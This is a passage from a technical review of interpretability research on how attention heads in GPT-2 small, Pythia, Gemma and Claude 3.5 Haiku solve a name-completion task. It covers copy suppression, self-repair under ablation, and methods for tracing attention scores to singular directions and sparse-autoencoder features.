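The margin is stricter than the logit difference, but it can still rise when only John's logit has fallen. The last column is a clearer test because it changes only if Mary's logit rises relative to that of a name unrelated to the sentence.

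When Dahiya and Blondin neutralised the heads that copied the repeated name, the logit difference rose by 0.80 and the margin by 0.50 in the early version of Pythia-160M. In Pythia-1B the increases were 0.38 and 0.14, and the 95% interval for the margin included zero, so the rise in logit difference there could come entirely from a lower logit for the repeated name.

The inhibition heads could likewise shift attention to "Mary" by lowering John's attention score or by raising Mary's. To tell which, researchers would have to compare both scores, before the softmax, with the score of a third token such as "store". The evidence so far suggests that they do some of both. Makelov and colleagues found that the repeated name lowers its own score in name mover 10.0, but the features that Kissane and colleagues traced through head 8.6 could also raise a correct name's score in name mover 9.9.

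### Copy suppression in head 10.7

It seems odd that a trained model would contain a head that lowers the correct answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained this by studying head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages similar to GPT-2's training data. The mechanism has four steps:

1. An earlier component predicts a word that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it predicts "love".
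2. The component writes this prediction into the residual stream at "and", where it becomes part of head 10.7's query.
3. The query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends to that word.
4. The head's OV matrix lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for other words, including the correct one, "war".

McDougall and colleagues called this copy suppression. On ordinary text, head 10.7 lowers the model's loss on average, but it makes predictions worse almost as often as it improves them. In the test sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", which also appears earlier, so head 10.7 suppresses it even though it is correct. The suppression is too weak to change the model's top answer.

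The researchers tested the steps separately. For the OV matrix, they calculated the logits that head 10.7 would add if it attended to only one token, and repeated this for every token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, the same was true for 78.2% of the tokens that received more than a tenth of the head's attention. The most suppressed token was often closely related to the attended one, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

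To test the QK matrix of head 10.7, the researchers built a query from the unembedding vector of a single token, as if the model were predicting only that token, and compared it with the keys of all the tokens in the vocabulary. For 95.7% of tokens, the predicted token's own key had the highest score. GPT-2 uses the same vectors for its embedding and unembedding matrices, so a head that looked for copies of the current token might also do well on this test. But the match was much weaker when the researchers built the query from the representation of a current token, so head 10.7 responds to what the model is predicting.

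The third figure, 76.9%, measures how much of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions these two behaviours explain together. At each position, the researchers kept head 10.7's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. From each of these, they kept only the part that lowered the token's own logit, and they replaced everything else with averages. They compared the resulting predictions with the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

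share explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the head's whole direct effect removed)

A score of 100% would mean that the head does nothing important besides copy suppression. The score depends on the measure, though, and copy suppression explained only 45% when measured by the absolute change in the model's loss. Many other late heads also scored above 50% on parts of the test, although head 10.7 had the highest score overall.

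The second step is the least well understood. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the head's attention using only the part of the query along each token's unembedding vector, they recovered just 25% of its effect. They reached 61% by including related words and fitting a correction for each token. The query must therefore contain something relevant besides the prediction.

Head 10.7's role is not specific to names. Olsson and colleagues had noticed heads in their larger models that detected repeated sequences like induction heads, but lowered the logit of the next token instead of raising it. McDougall and colleagues found that 10.7 had the highest score in GPT-2 small both for this behaviour on random tokens and for copy suppression in the name task. Other researchers had suggested that such heads favour true statements by suppressing false ones in the prompt. *Tracing Facts or just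 Copies* (2025) contrasts this with the hypothesis that they suppress copying in general, including copying of true statements, and notes that the earlier findings about 10.7 may point to the more general role.

### Content heads also steer attention

In the name task, the prediction that triggers copy suppression comes from name movers 9.6 and 9.9. McDougall and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the negative heads' input from the name movers with its value from three-name prompts. The negative heads normally attend more to the correct name than to S1, but the replacement shrank this gap in attention weight to 0.08 for head 10.7 and almost zero for head 11.10.

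The unembedding matrix turns a name mover's output into a higher logit for "Mary", and the negative heads' QK matrices turn the same output into more attention to "Mary". An experiment that measured only the effect on later queries would therefore show that the name movers control where other heads look, just as the inhibition heads do.

McDougall and colleagues also examined the weights that connect the name movers to each later head. They used 141 names from GPT-2's vocabulary to test how copying a name would change the later head's attention to that name. The negative heads attended more to the copied name and the backup heads attended less. So when the name movers copy "Mary", the negative heads suppress "Mary" more and the backup heads copy it less.

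This second influence has the same form as inhibition, in that an earlier head writes into a later head's query and the later head attends less to a token. Makelov and colleagues found in 2024 that name movers 9.6 and 9.9 also lower the correct name's attention score in name mover 10.0. If lowering a later head's attention were enough to make a head an inhibition head, these two name movers would count as inhibition heads.

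### Removing the name movers

When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers in GPT-2 small with averages, the logit difference on the task fell by only 5%, even though these heads do most of the copying. They then repeated their search for heads with a direct effect on the logits and discovered the backup heads, which had taken over.

The name movers' influence on later queries explains much of this self-repair. Once the name movers no longer predict "Mary", the negative heads attend to that name less, so they suppress it less. The backup heads no longer receive the output that reduced their attention to "Mary", so they attend to it more and copy it. Both changes raise the logit difference. For example, a negative head that contributed −2 before the removal and −0.5 afterwards raises the logit difference by 1.5 without copying anything.

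McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's share of the repair by comparing its direct contribution to the logit difference before the removal, x, with its contribution afterwards, y:

share of head h = (y_h − x_h) / Σ_i (y_i − x_i)

The negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, together accounted for 39% of the total change in the later heads' contributions. The researchers attribute almost all of this to copy suppression, because the negative heads' preference for "Mary" nearly disappears without the name movers' output. The figure doesn't mean that the negative heads alone would restore 39% of the model's performance.

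Copy suppression doesn't explain everything the negative heads do after the removal. If they attended equally to both names, they would lower both logits by similar amounts, and their effect on the logit difference should be close to zero. But Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7's effect became positive, so it must have been suppressing "John" more than "Mary", and neither paper explains why.

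McDougall and colleagues tested whether the backup heads, like the negative heads, read the prediction of "Mary" along its unembedding direction but respond in the opposite way. They removed only that direction from what the later heads' queries receive from the name movers, and most of the backup heads hardly changed. The part of the name movers' output that suppresses the backup heads must therefore lie mainly along other directions, and the researchers could not say what it represents. Even for head 10.7, these other directions mattered slightly more than the unembedding direction in the breakdown of its attention scores.

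Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, offered a speculative answer. They observed that on ordinary text, the backup heads sometimes move names while the name movers are still in place, so "backup" may describe their role in this task rather than what they do in general. Perhaps an earlier component signals that a name needs copying, and the first head able to copy it does so and signals that the job is done. Removing the name movers would then leave the first signal in place for a later head to act on. When the researchers gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to move names. This fits the idea but doesn't isolate a "done" signal, because it also skips all the computation in between. They add that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair.

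Wang and colleagues guessed that the model learned to compensate because of dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Later results show that dropout isn't needed to explain the compensation, although it may contribute. McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, and Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models.

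### What self-repair does to ablation

Ablation means removing a component and measuring how much the model's performance suffers. By this measure, the name movers hardly matter, even though they do most of the copying in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the gap between what a head contributes directly and what the model loses without it:

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

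If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

They measured this in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text, replacing one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text. Many late heads showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the prediction improved after the replacement. Self-repair is therefore usually less regular than it is in the name task.

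Part of this compensation happens without any other head. It occurs even in Pythia-1B's last layer, which has no heads or MLPs after it, because of the final layer normalisation. A head that helps predict the right token usually writes in a similar direction to other components, so removing its output reduces the spread of the final activations, which the normalisation divides by. Dividing by a smaller number enlarges the remaining output, including the other components' contributions to the correct logit. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they warn against treating the figure as precise.

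MLPs also help compensate for a removed head, because some of their neurons normally cancel part of what that head writes and cancel less once it is gone. In Llama-7B, the neuron in the last MLP that compensated most made up for 10% of the direct effect of head 30.8 on more than 40% of the tokens tested.

Holding later attention fixed prevents only some of this compensation. In the name task, the negative heads would keep attending to "Mary" and lowering its logit, and the backup heads would not shift their attention to it, so removing the name movers should cause a drop of far more than 5%. But the MLPs and the final normalisation could still compensate. To measure a head's direct contribution alone, researchers must also freeze these or use path patching. Rushing and Nanda also advise against replacing outputs with zero, which disturbs the normalisation most.

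Measuring direct effects reveals the name movers but would miss the inhibition heads, which act mostly through other heads. Ablation reveals the inhibition heads because later heads depend on them, so the two measures are complementary. A large direct effect with a small ablation effect suggests self-repair. A small direct effect with a large ablation effect suggests that the head acts through later components.

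Searches for important heads can still work without these precautions. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components matter far more than the rest, so they should usually stand out even if self-repair hides a good part of their effect. Ablation is less reliable for borderline components, for comparing how much two heads matter, and in narrow tasks where the repair is nearly complete. A search that keeps only the heads that help with the task will also miss the negative heads, which affect the output and account for much of the repair.

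### A head or a pathway?

Some heads fit two rows of the diagnostics table. Dahiya and Blondin looked for the head that contributed most to the correct answer in each of three fully trained Pythia models, and found head 8.9 in Pythia-160M, 12.12 in Pythia-410M and 11.0 in Pythia-1B. From END, these heads put 0.93, 0.34 and 0.53 of their attention on S2, where an inhibition head would attend. But their outputs also point in a direction that lowers the repeated name's logit, as a negative head's output would if it attended to that name.

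Replacing head 8.9's output with an average lowered Pythia-160M's logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13. This drop includes the head's direct effect on the repeated name and any effect on later queries. Dahiya and Blondin call 8.9 a "suppressing" head and didn't test how much of the drop depends on later attention. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists it as a copy suppression head, separately from the inhibition heads and negative name movers in the same model. The direct effect supports that label, but a run with later attention held fixed is needed to show whether 8.9 is also an inhibition head.

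Head 8.10 in GPT-2 small is a mixed case. In the name task, it is one of the four heads that redirect the name movers. On ordinary text, McDougall and colleagues counted it among the negative heads because its direct effect on the output noticeably increases the model's uncertainty. It was also the only head in layers 0 to 8 whose direct effect changed the average loss by at least 0.05. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, some inhibition heads were among the heads that directly raised the logit difference, so even in the name task, inhibition heads don't act only through the name movers' queries.

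"Inhibition" is therefore better understood as the name of a pathway, in which one head's output changes another head's query and so lowers that head's attention to a particular token. The same output can affect each component that reads it differently. For example, the output vector of name mover 9.9 raises a name's logit, increases the negative heads' attention to that name and reduces the backup heads' attention to it. Calling 7.9 or 8.6 an inhibition head is a reasonable shorthand in the name task, where the pathway to the name movers dominates, but the head may act differently on other text or in other tasks.

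## Can a head's attention be traced from a single prompt?

Path patching needs a second, altered prompt. Wang and colleagues averaged its results over many pairs of prompts, which hides any variation between prompts. If an inhibition pathway can be active only on some text, it would help to be able to find it from a single run of the model on one prompt.

Splitting an attention score into contributions takes only one run of the model, but it produces thousands of terms. Most earlier heads write at least a little into the directions that a given later head reads, whether or not those heads matter for the task.

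### Filtering a score by singular direction

In 2024, Gabriel Franco and Mark Crovella proposed a filter in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*. They applied singular value decomposition to the later head's QK matrix, which turns each score into a sum of 64 terms (leaving biases aside):

score(d, s) = Σ_k σ_k (x_dᵀ u_k)(v_kᵀ x_s) / √64

Here u_k is a direction on the query side, v_k is its partner on the key side, and σ_k is the strength of the pair. A term is large only if the destination's residual stream has a large component along u_k and the source's has a large component along v_k. These terms change with the text, unlike composition scores, which depend only on the weights.

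A few large positive terms usually make up most of the score, while the others roughly cancel. Franco and Crovella therefore drop the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less. Suppose the terms were 9, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −3. The last four add up to −1, so the method drops them and keeps 9 and 6. In GPT-2 small it typically keeps 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three. Inhibition head 8.6 used about the same six directions across prompts. Previous-token head 4.11 mostly used one, and duplicate-token head 3.0 used many, as expected of a head that has to compare whole tokens.

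The next step is to measure how much each earlier head writes into the directions that remain. If o is the earlier head's output at a position, then

query-side contribution = Σ_k √σ_k (u_kᵀ o_d)

key-side contribution = Σ_k √σ_k (v_kᵀ o_s)

where the sums run over the selected directions only. The square root divides the strength of each pair equally between the two sides.

The filter made a large difference for name movers 9.9 and 10.0. With all 64 directions, many heads appeared to contribute to their queries at END, and the inhibition heads did not stand out. Most of the middle-layer heads no longer appeared to contribute when only the selected directions were used, and 8.6 stood out for both name movers. Inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 also became visible for 9.9.

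To trace a whole circuit, Franco and Crovella started from the three name movers on 256 prompts and worked backwards. At each step they kept the smallest set of earlier heads that supplied 70% of the contributions. They continued from a head only if it put more than half of its attention on one token, and they ignored attention to the first token, which heads often attend to by default.

Connections that occurred more than 170 times linked 21 heads. Eleven of these are among the 16 heads in the original circuit that such a trace could reach, for a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.69. Up to three of the eleven are the name movers where the trace began, so the real agreement may be lower. But a head the trace found outside the original circuit isn't necessarily a mistake, because patching with three-name prompts can't find a head that writes the same thing on both prompts, such as one that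 marks a word as a name.

On the key side of the trace, heads very early in the model write the important signals at the correct name. In head 9.9, the strength of the key-side signal cleanly separates names from other words. This could explain why 9.9 attends to names, but the signal's strength alone doesn't explain why 9.9 attends to one name more than another.

The method has a serious gap in tracing inhibition because it counts only positive contributions to the score of the token that the head attends to. If an inhibition head lowered John's score and left Mary's unchanged, the trace would miss it. The method would also credit a head that raised every score equally, even though that head had no effect on attention. Head 8.6 stands out, which suggests that its output raises the correct name's score, but it may raise other scores as well.

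### Accounting for the competing tokens

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) used a method known as ACC to search for the components and directions that would have to be missing for the head not to attend to the token. Because the softmax is nonlinear, they replaced the attention weight with a simpler quantity, "relative attention". In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster on the method, they explain that this is the attended token's score minus the average score of all the other tokens.

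Relative attention averages over all competing tokens equally, so it measures inhibition poorly. The test sentence has 14 tokens, so 13 compete with "Mary". Suppose the first "John" has the same score as "Mary" and the rest score far lower. Lowering John's score by 2 raises Mary's attention weight from 0.5 to 0.88, but raises Mary's relative attention by only 2/13, or 0.15. Lowering the other 12 scores by 2 hardly changes Mary's attention weight, but raises Mary's relative attention by 24/13, or 1.85.

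The successor method, ACC++, works with the attention weight itself. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, describe the following steps:

1. Choose a head, a destination and the token it attends to, and decide whether to explain the query side or the key side.
2. Split what each earlier component wrote into 64 parts, one for each singular direction on that side. For head 9.9, 119 contributions give 7,616 candidates.
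3. Calculate how much each candidate adds to the score of every source position, including those the head ignored.
4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight after the softmax.
5. Remove candidates from the top of the ranking, recalculating the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that explain the attention.

The ranking uses integrated gradients, along a path that multiplies all the scores by a number t that rises from 0 to 1:

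effect of i = ∫₀¹ p_s(t) [C_is − Σ_j p_j(t) C_ij] dt

C_ij is what candidate i adds to the score of position j, s is the attended position, and p_j(t) is the attention weight on j at that point of the path. The bracket is what the candidate adds to the attended token's score minus the attention-weighted average of what it adds to all tokens' scores. A candidate that adds the same amount to every score gets zero. One that lowers only the score of John, a competing token, gets a positive value, which is larger when John has more attention weight.

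Averaging over the path also handles a saturated softmax. Suppose Mary and John are the only tokens, and a single inhibition signal lowers John's score by 3.9, which raises Mary's weight from 0.5 to 0.98. Averaging attributes the full rise of 0.48 to the signal, while the gradient at the end of the path would attribute only 0.08 to it.

ACC represented biases by adding an extra entry to each vector. ACC++ instead converts them into fixed vectors and adds these to the residual stream:

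score(d, s) = (x_d + c_Q)ᵀ W_QK (x_s + c_K) / √64

The query weights map c_Q to the query bias, and the key weights map c_K to the key bias. ACC++ also applies rotary encoding to the residual stream, so each head needs one decomposition instead of one for every distance between tokens.

ACC++ builds a circuit by starting with the components that directly affect the logits. For each attention head among them, it finds the signals behind the head's attention, then repeats the process for the heads that wrote those signals. These circuits are 2 to 10 times smaller than those from ACC and match previously published circuits about as well. Most signals need only one singular direction. Removing or strengthening these signals changed performance on the name task substantially, while the same edits to random signals had much weaker effects.

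### What do the signals represent?

Franco and colleagues used language models to label the signals. For each signal, they searched 10,000 texts for the pairs of tokens on which it was strongest. One model described what the top examples had in common. Another judged whether the description fitted each of 20 top examples and 20 random ones, which weren't labeled as top or random. The researchers counted a signal as interpretable if the second model accepted significantly more of the top examples than of the random ones. This is a modest standard, since a description can pass and still be vague or partly wrong.

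They also took 3,000 versions of the name task and traced a circuit for every prompt that a model answered correctly. Each of the 15 wordings appeared both with the correct name first and with the repeated name first. They grouped circuits that shared many connections, treating each singular direction as a separate connection.

| Model | Interpretable signals | What the circuits group by |
|---|---|---|
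| GPT-2 small | 63% | Name order |
| Pythia-160M | 50% | Wording |
| Gemma-2 2B | 31% | Neither, clearly |

The groups were less distinct when the researchers compared only which heads appeared. Prompts therefore differ more in the signals that pass between heads than in which heads appear, and averaging a circuit over many prompts can hide this difference.

In GPT-2 small, different features lead name mover head 9.9 to attend to the correct name, depending on the order of the two names. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a feature at "Kelly" that was automatically labeled as the second item in a parallel pair. The feature's strongest examples in ordinary text come mostly from code and mathematics, such as "a2" following "a1". Head 8.6 attends from END to "Jack" and writes the same feature into the residual stream at END, so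 9.9's query matches "Kelly".

Franco and colleagues say that head 8.6 suppresses "Jack" here, but the match they describe attracts attention to "Kelly". Either effect would help the model choose the right name, and the trace doesn't show how much each name's score changed. The label also fits Kissane and colleagues' finding that the position signal depends largely on which side of "and" a name is on.

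With the names reversed, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the correct name is the first item instead of the second. The labels for the signals that make head 9.9 attend to "Justin" are vaguer and refer to parallel or repeating structures in general.

The two mechanisms are related, however. The researchers compared the query-side signals reaching head 9.9 in the most typical circuit for each name order and found that they had a negative cosine similarity. Because the head's singular directions are perpendicular to one another, the two circuits must share at least one direction and use it with opposite signs. This resembles the direction of head 8.10 that Merullo and colleagues scaled, whose sign determined which name 9.9 avoided. Head 5.9 receives nearly the same signals in both circuits.

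In Pythia-160M, a small change in the prompt's wording can add a step to the circuit. One template has two people "working at" a place, and another has them "commuting to" it, so the second contains "to" twice. In the typical circuit for the second template, head 4.5 also attends from the final "to" to itself and adds a signal that seems to mark it as the word before a noun phrase. Franco and colleagues suggest that this distinguishes the "to" that should be followed by a name from the earlier one.

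The researchers then translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese, and traced 800 prompts in mGPT, a multilingual model. mGPT used mostly the same heads and MLPs in all four languages. Its circuits grouped first by name order, then by language within each order. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits grouped by language but not by name order.

Languages with similar grammar had more similar circuits. In mGPT, the average difference between two languages' circuits correlated with a measure of their syntactic distance (0.83) and with their distance on the language family tree (0.88). In Gemma-2 2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84. Four languages make only six pairs, so these correlations are suggestive at best.

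### Attention to a name, or to the right name?

ACC++ stops removing signals when one attention weight falls below its threshold, regardless of where the attention moves. For the name task, the threshold was 2.5 times the weight each token would get if attention were spread evenly, or about 0.18 at the end of a 14-token sentence. Removing an inhibition signal should shift attention from "Mary" to "John", while removing a signal that makes the head attend to names could shift it to some other kind of word. Either removal lowers the weight on "Mary", so both kinds of signal can appear in the explanation.

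The traces in GPT-2 small include signals that help the name movers find a name. MLPs in layers 0, 1, 2, 7 and 8 and head 0.8 mark "Justin" as a proper noun, and a matching signal at END makes heads 9.9 and 10.0 attend to it more. But being a proper noun doesn't distinguish "Justin" from "Daniel". To isolate inhibition in a trace, researchers would have to check which token gains the attention that "Mary" loses.

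The set of signals may also not be the smallest possible, because ACC++ ranks the candidates only once, before removing any, even though each removal changes how much the others matter. The threshold is a rule of thumb based on the distribution of attention weights, and lowering it produces larger circuits. The trace also stops at any MLP it reaches, so it can show that an MLP wrote a signal but not what caused it to.

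Explaining a head's attention doesn't fully explain the model's answer. In a 2024 study, Franco and Crovella removed some of the signals entering head 9.6's query. The head's attention scores fell as expected, but the model's performance improved. Later components could have compensated, or head 9.6's attention may not always help.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) instead works backward from the answer with a method called UNPACK. UNPACK takes the logit difference from a single run and divides the credit for it among the components that produced it, then among the components that fed those, and so on back to the input. At each attention head, a third of the credit goes back through the query, a third through the keys and a third through the values.

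On 100 prompts, UNPACK found inhibition heads among the contributors to the name movers' queries in every case, with a median rank of first. They were among the contributors to the keys in 48% of cases, with a median rank of tenth. UNPACK also ranked the duplicate token and induction heads highest among the contributors to the inhibition heads' values. These results match those of path patching on both the heads and the routes, and UNPACK doesn't need an altered prompt. But it divides up the raw score of the attended token, so it would still credit a component that raised every token's score equally.

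These rankings exclude layer 0, whose components received high credit on every prompt, including those with three different names. Chen and colleagues compare these components to a bias term. They also acknowledge that a large contribution doesn't prove that the model needs a component. To find the components tied to the task, they measured how much less often each component appeared among the contributors when no name was repeated. In layers 2 to 6, heads from the known connections appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often. In layers 7 and 8, which contain the inhibition heads, the drop was only about 15 points, while some components outside the known connections dropped by as much as 19.

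The comparison therefore doesn't clearly single out the inhibition heads. They may write into the name movers' queries whether or not a name is repeated, with the repetition changing only what they write. If so, measuring how often a head contributes would miss that change, which matters most, and researchers would still need a second prompt to see it.

### When do singular directions match features?

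Singular value decomposition produces perpendicular directions for any matrix, so these directions may not correspond to anything the model represents. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) investigated whether they do, using a small artificial model whose features they could observe directly. The model stored 20 features as directions in a 10-dimensional space. They trained its one attention head to attend when a particular feature was present at the destination and another at the source.

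After training, the head's strongest pair of singular directions lined up with those two features, and the remaining features became perpendicular to both. The result also held for a head that tracked 20 pairs of features in a model with 100 features and 50 dimensions.

The researchers proved a version of this for a head that responds to one pair of features. Training gives the head a QK matrix with a single pair of singular directions, and the direction on the query side is

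u ∝ Σ_X⁻¹ x₁, where Σ_X = Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ

The head looks for feature x₁, and the sum runs over all the features that can occur at the destination. If these features are spread evenly in every direction, Σ_X is a multiple of the identity matrix and u points along x₁. If many features are concentrated in some directions, the inverse of Σ_X tilts u away from those directions.

Real features are unlikely to spread evenly. The researchers used sparse autoencoder features as a stand-in to estimate how unevenly GPT-2's features are spread, and built the same range into the artificial model. Even near the top of that range, the average cosine similarity between features and singular directions stayed above 0.75. When a head had to track more features than it had dimensions, some features had to share a direction, but most singular directions still matched one feature.

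The researchers couldn't directly test whether singular directions match features in real language models, because the true features are unknown. They instead tested whether a few directions account for a head's attention, as expected if the directions match features and only a few relevant features are present. In Pythia-160M, one to four directions typically sufficed for the heads involved in the name task, and this pattern developed during training. The pattern disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular directions while keeping their strengths, so it doesn't arise merely because a few directions are much stronger than the rest.

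This result is necessary for the match but not sufficient, because a head could also build its scores from a few directions if each one stood for a mixture of features that tend to occur together. The researchers raise the possibility that some singular directions may point to where many features cluster rather than to any single feature. In Gemma-2 2B, fewer than a third of the ACC++ signals passed the interpretability test, so it is safer, at least in that model, to treat a singular direction as a candidate feature than as a confirmed one.

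## Can an attention score be explained by named features?

Singular value decomposition finds a head's directions, and researchers then have to work out what they represent. Another approach starts with features that already have labels, usually from a sparse autoencoder, and calculates how much each one adds to an attention score. If a feature labelled "this name has occurred before" lowered a name's score, researchers could describe inhibition in terms a person can check.

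### Multiplying out the score

A sparse autoencoder approximates the residual stream at a position as a sum of active features:

x_d = Σ_i f_i(d) φ_i + β + ε_d

Here φ_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i(d) is its activation, meaning how strongly it is present at d. The vector β is a constant bias, and the error ε_d is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Writing the stream at the source position in the same way gives

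score(d, s) = (Σ_i f_i(d) φ_i + β + ε_d)ᵀ W_QK (Σ_j f_j(s) φ_j + β + ε_s) / √64

Multiplied out, this has one term for each pair of active features, one in the query and one in the key:

contribution(i, j) = f_i(d) f_j(s) (φ_iᵀ W_QK φ_j) / √64

The remaining terms have a bias or an error in place of one or both features. All the terms add up to the score if layer normalisation is held at its value from that run. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) splits scores this way in GPT-2 small. Kamath and colleagues applied the idea to Claude 3.5 Haiku and call it QK attribution.

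Here is an invented example for a name mover at END, with only the two names competing:

| Query side | Key side | Adds to Mary's score | Adds to John's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a name comes next" | "name" | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| "John is repeated" | "John" | 0 | −2.0 |
| bias | "name" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| all terms with errors | | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Total | | 3.7 | 1.4 |

The second row is a negative pair. If "John is repeated" has an activation of 2, "John" has an activation of 1, and their directions contribute −1 through the QK matrix, the product is −2. This pair raises Mary's attention weight from 0.57 to 0.91.

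Real lists are much longer. One of Ge and colleagues' autoencoders covers the residual stream that the layer 9 heads of GPT-2 small read. It averages about 101 active features per position, so a single score has roughly 10,000 feature pairs. It also leaves about 13% of the variance in the error term, which has no label.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Anthropic's researchers developed QK attribution to fill a gap in their earlier method, attribution graphs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced these graphs, which show how features on a particular prompt lead to other features and finally to the output. The method replaces the model's MLPs with a transcoder, a network that imitates them using sparse features, and freezes all the attention weights. This makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, much as in the thought experiment by Elhage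 and colleagues.

Such a graph misses the main step when the answer depends on which words the model attends to. In the "Aunt Sally" example, it connects "Sally" features directly to the output "Sally" without explaining why any head attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues had the same problem when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a three-option question about the year World War II ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of features at option B, but not how it chose that option. They wrote that the graphs were essentially useless in many such cases.

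Such a graph would also leave out most of what inhibition heads do in the name task. It would show the name movers copying "Mary", but not how inhibition heads change the name movers' queries, because queries affect only the attention weights, which the method treats as fixed.

QK attribution explains a head's scores, but researchers also need to know which heads matter for the output. For this, Kamath and colleagues calculate head loadings, which divide the connection between two features among the heads that carry it. If feature i is active at source position s, and feature j is active one layer later at destination d with direction ψ_j, the loading of head h is

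loading(h) = f_i(s) f_j(d) (ψ_jᵀ W_OV φ_i) × weight_h(d, s)

where W_OV is the head's own OV matrix. A head has a large loading if it attends from d to s and its OV matrix turns the first feature into the second. The researchers trace the output back through the graph, pick the heads with large loadings, and then use QK attribution to find out why those heads attended where they did.

Computing head loadings requires changing the graph. Information can pass between features several layers apart through chains of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. The researchers therefore used autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each connection crosses only one layer of attention. The drawback is that effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt it came from.

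### Changing a query in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In one case study, Kamath and colleagues asked the model a yes-or-no question, whether the colour of a banana is yellow. It answered "Yes", and when they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered "No". They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence that it did.

In both prompts, features at "banana" fed into the features that led to the answer. Those "banana" features differed slightly between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the different answers. The answers differed because different heads carried the information. One group, which the researchers call concordance heads, attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted together, and another group, the discordance heads, did so when the two didn't fit. QK attribution showed that this happened because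 the pair of "yellow" in the query and "banana" in the key raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, while "red" and "banana" did the reverse.

To test this, the researchers kept the yellow prompt but changed the input to these heads' queries, adding a "red" feature and subtracting a "yellow" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also change the answer, though going from "No" to "Yes" took a larger adjustment. The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

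The experiment changed only the queries of the selected heads, so it is good evidence that named features in a query can control where a head attends. "Yellow" also had an inhibitory effect, lowering the discordance heads' attention to "banana". But the researchers did not trace the colour features to an earlier head that wrote them, so the study does not identify an inhibition head.

The other case studies show what a score can consist of:

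- After "Aunt Mary Sue" and a later "Aunt Mary", the heads that find "Sue" match "Mary" in the query with "the token after Mary" in the key. Separately, they match features for the names of aunts and uncles on both sides. Mixed pairs contribute little.
- In the World War II question, the query's bias term matches a "correct answer" feature in the key. The heads therefore tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more so when the prompt calls for a choice. The researchers could not find out how the model computes that feature, because error terms hid its inputs from other tokens.
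- When the model gives the opposite of the French word "petit", weakening the "opposite" features in the query makes it offer synonyms instead. Weakening "adjective" features in the key has a similar but smaller effect.

Self-repair complicates these interventions. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, the researchers needed to change fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention of all the others. They suspect that without this freezing, later heads compensate by attending to "Sally", but they left a closer study for future work.

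### The name task in features

In 2024, Ge and colleagues had already analyzed the name task in GPT-2 small at the level of features. They compared two sentences that both end in "John gave the bag to" and differ only in which of the two names comes first.

When John comes first, as in "John and Mary", a feature at "Mary" marks it as the name after "and". At the second "John", induction features carry the information that "and" followed the first "John". At END, another feature uses this information to look for a name that came after "and", so the name movers' queries match the key at "Mary".

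When Mary comes first, this can't work because GPT-2 cannot look ahead, so nothing at "Mary" can record that "and" follows. The key instead has a feature for a person or object likely to be the main topic, and the features at END match that. According to Ge and colleagues, the repeated "John" suppresses the feature that would have matched the name after "and". The same kinds of head are active in both sentences, but the features are entirely different. This fits Kissane and colleagues' finding that much of the position signal depends on "and", and it gives a reason why the two name orders need different features.

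In this account, the inhibition heads' output attracts the name movers to the correct name. Suppression happens one step earlier, when the repeated name keeps a competing feature from becoming active. Franco and colleagues also described attraction to the correct name when they traced head 8.6, so "inhibition" may describe the effect on the repeated name better than it describes the mechanism.

The evidence is thin, however. Ge and colleagues examined one sentence for each name order and relied on attribution, without testing what happens when a feature is removed. They call their own interpretation non-rigorous. They also list the inhibition heads as 7.3, 7.6 and 8.10, whereas the original four were 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10.

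### Finding features by contrast

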